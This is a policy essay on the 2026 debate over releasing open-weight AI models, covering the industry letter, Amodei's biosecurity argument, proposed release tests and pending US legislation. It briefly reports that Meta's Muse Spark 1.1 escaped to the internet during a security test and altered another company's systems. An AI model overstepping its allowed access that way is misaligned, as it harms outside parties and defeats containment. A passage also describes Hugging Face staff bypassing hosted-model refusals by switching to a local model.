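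NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* lists the 25 original signatories of the companies' letter of 24 July. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 by 2 August. Google and OpenAI joined late, and Anthropic did not sign.

The signatories' best argument is that keeping models closed is also dangerous. A hosted service can be broken into, and it can fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect. If a handful of providers serve everyone, each is a single point of failure. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the version with the later signatories, adds that attackers will use advanced AI in any case, so defenders need models of comparable ability. The signatories also want customers to be able to change supplier without losing what they have built. Many of the signatories have a commercial interest, because they sell chips, cloud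 services or products that cheap open models make more attractive.

Amodei has a commercial interest too, and David Sacks and others accused Anthropic of using safety to protect its business. Amodei replied on 27 July that Anthropic had never advocated a ban and that open-weight models without dangerous abilities were a public good. He argued that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would not stop terrorists or criminals, because they are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He wanted mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

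He disagreed with the signatories mainly about biology. He feared that a capable model might let someone use widely available materials to quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence would take years even if all went well. In that case, giving everyone the same model would help attackers more than defenders. He did not claim to know this, and wanted tests to settle it. He also accepted that testing would have to be worldwide to be effective, which would require China's agreement.

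The signatories and Amodei may be closer than the argument suggested. The signatories asked for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". If a test before release can demonstrate the harm, the two sides want something similar, but if someone has to get hurt first, the protections will always come after the weights are public.

### Buytaert's test for blocking a release

*Responsibility follows control* (Buytaert, 2026) tries to say when a government should step in. Dries Buytaert, who founded the open-source website-building program Drupal, strongly supports open weights. He would normally let developers publish and would give each participant duties that match what they control. Developers would have to test their models, websites to check the files they distribute, and companies that build products to limit what the model can do without human approval.

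He would let a government block a release only if there were clear evidence that publishing the model would make catastrophic harm much easier than it already is with hosted models and other tools. There would also have to be clear evidence that blocking the release would substantially reduce the danger, not just move the release to another country or website. By catastrophic he means mass deaths or damage to society on a similar scale. In July 2026 he had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model met this standard, but he thought one eventually would.

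Both conditions are sensible, and the second corresponds to r in the example above. The demand for clear evidence is harder to justify for a short delay. The developer in the example saw only a 10% chance of serious harm, which is not clear evidence, but waiting for good tests was still worth 7.2, compared with 3 for publishing at once. A government could require the tests for every highly capable model and keep Buytaert's standard for a lasting prohibition, which would do far more harm than a delay if it turned out to be a mistake.

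MacCarthy (2026) writes in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that the US administration's voluntary safety review apparently left out open-weight models in the summer of 2026. He gives the example of Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a hosted model that reached the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of its successor, and MacCarthy sees no reason why that should exempt the successor from the same checks. If anything, the successor needs more testing, because Meta will not be able to correct the released copies.

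MacCarthy would also ban models that fail. He compares this with bans on guns and child abuse images, which he considers worthwhile even though some people break them. A ban on a model is much more useful against the few people who could do catastrophic harm if it is imposed before the model is published rather than after.

### When permanence is an advantage

Permanence makes a harmful release more serious, but it also protects people who rely on a safe model. No company can withdraw their copy to sell a newer model, and no government can switch it off, as the US government in effect did with Fable 5. In March 2023 OpenAI gave users of Codex, its hosted programming model, three days' notice that it would end access, although about 100 academic papers had used the model. After protests, OpenAI let researchers keep using it. With downloaded weights, they could have repeated their experiments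 without the company's permission.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company's staff used AI to reconstruct the July intrusion from a log of more than 17,000 events. Safeguards on hosted models blocked the real attack commands in the log, so the staff ran Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines. The work took hours instead of the usual days, and the passwords and keys in the log never left the company.

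Hugging Face advises other organisations to choose and check such a model before they need it. It earns its money from open models, but its reasons are specific and would apply to any company in the same position. It also said the episode was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. A provider could have avoided the refusals by approving security teams in advance, though those teams would still have had to send the provider their secrets. GLM-5.2 was some months behind the best hosted models, so the case supports publishing models of about that strength more than publishing the strongest.

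The earlier example can include this benefit. Suppose that a safe model is worth 12 if users know that nobody can take it away, and 10 if the developer could recall it. With a probability p of serious harm, permanent release is better than recallable release if

12(1 − p) − 60p > 10(1 − p) − 5p

which is true when p is below about 3.5%. For a model that is very unlikely to cause a disaster, permanence is then something to want. As the danger grows, the ability to recall becomes worth more than the assurance. A developer that publishes weights cannot choose the recallable version, so for a riskier model it has to keep the weights and offer access instead.

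### Will Washington get the power to block a release?

In September 2026, US senators were negotiating a bill that would let the government block the release of an unsafe model. According to Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, the bill would apply to the most advanced models and require developers to design them to prevent catastrophic risks. A company could challenge a blocked release in federal court. The bill would also stop states from enforcing some of their own laws on the same risks.

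Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) adds that the commerce secretary might be able to demand proof of reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test a model. The negotiators had published no text by mid-September, and Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, says the main dispute is over who runs the safety tests.

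The talks then stalled. On 29 September, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the two parties had not agreed on a bill and that any committee vote would have to wait until after the November election. Democrats won both houses in that election. Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican who led the talks with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, told reporters he hoped for common ground on catastrophic risk in the next Congress, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. In early December, WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* reported that there was still no consensus on the main ideas for a law.

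A House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would give the commerce secretary a similar power. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) explains that the secretary could issue an emergency order to suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed "an imminent catastrophic risk". Lau and colleagues report that Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, is rewriting the bill and may go ahead without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte.

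Either power would work on open weights only if officials used it before publication. They would need to know what a model can do while its developer still has the only copies, so compulsory testing is at least as important as the power to block. A law limited to the most advanced models might also miss open-weight models, which are usually some months behind. An American order would not bind Chinese developers such as Moonshot and Z.ai.

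Trump suggested in September that he would not sign a bill with new rules for AI, because he considered existing powers sufficient. If he vetoes one, Congress needs a two-thirds vote in each house to override him. Democrats will have 56 of the 100 senators and at least 259 of the 435 representatives, so they would need at least 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives to join them.
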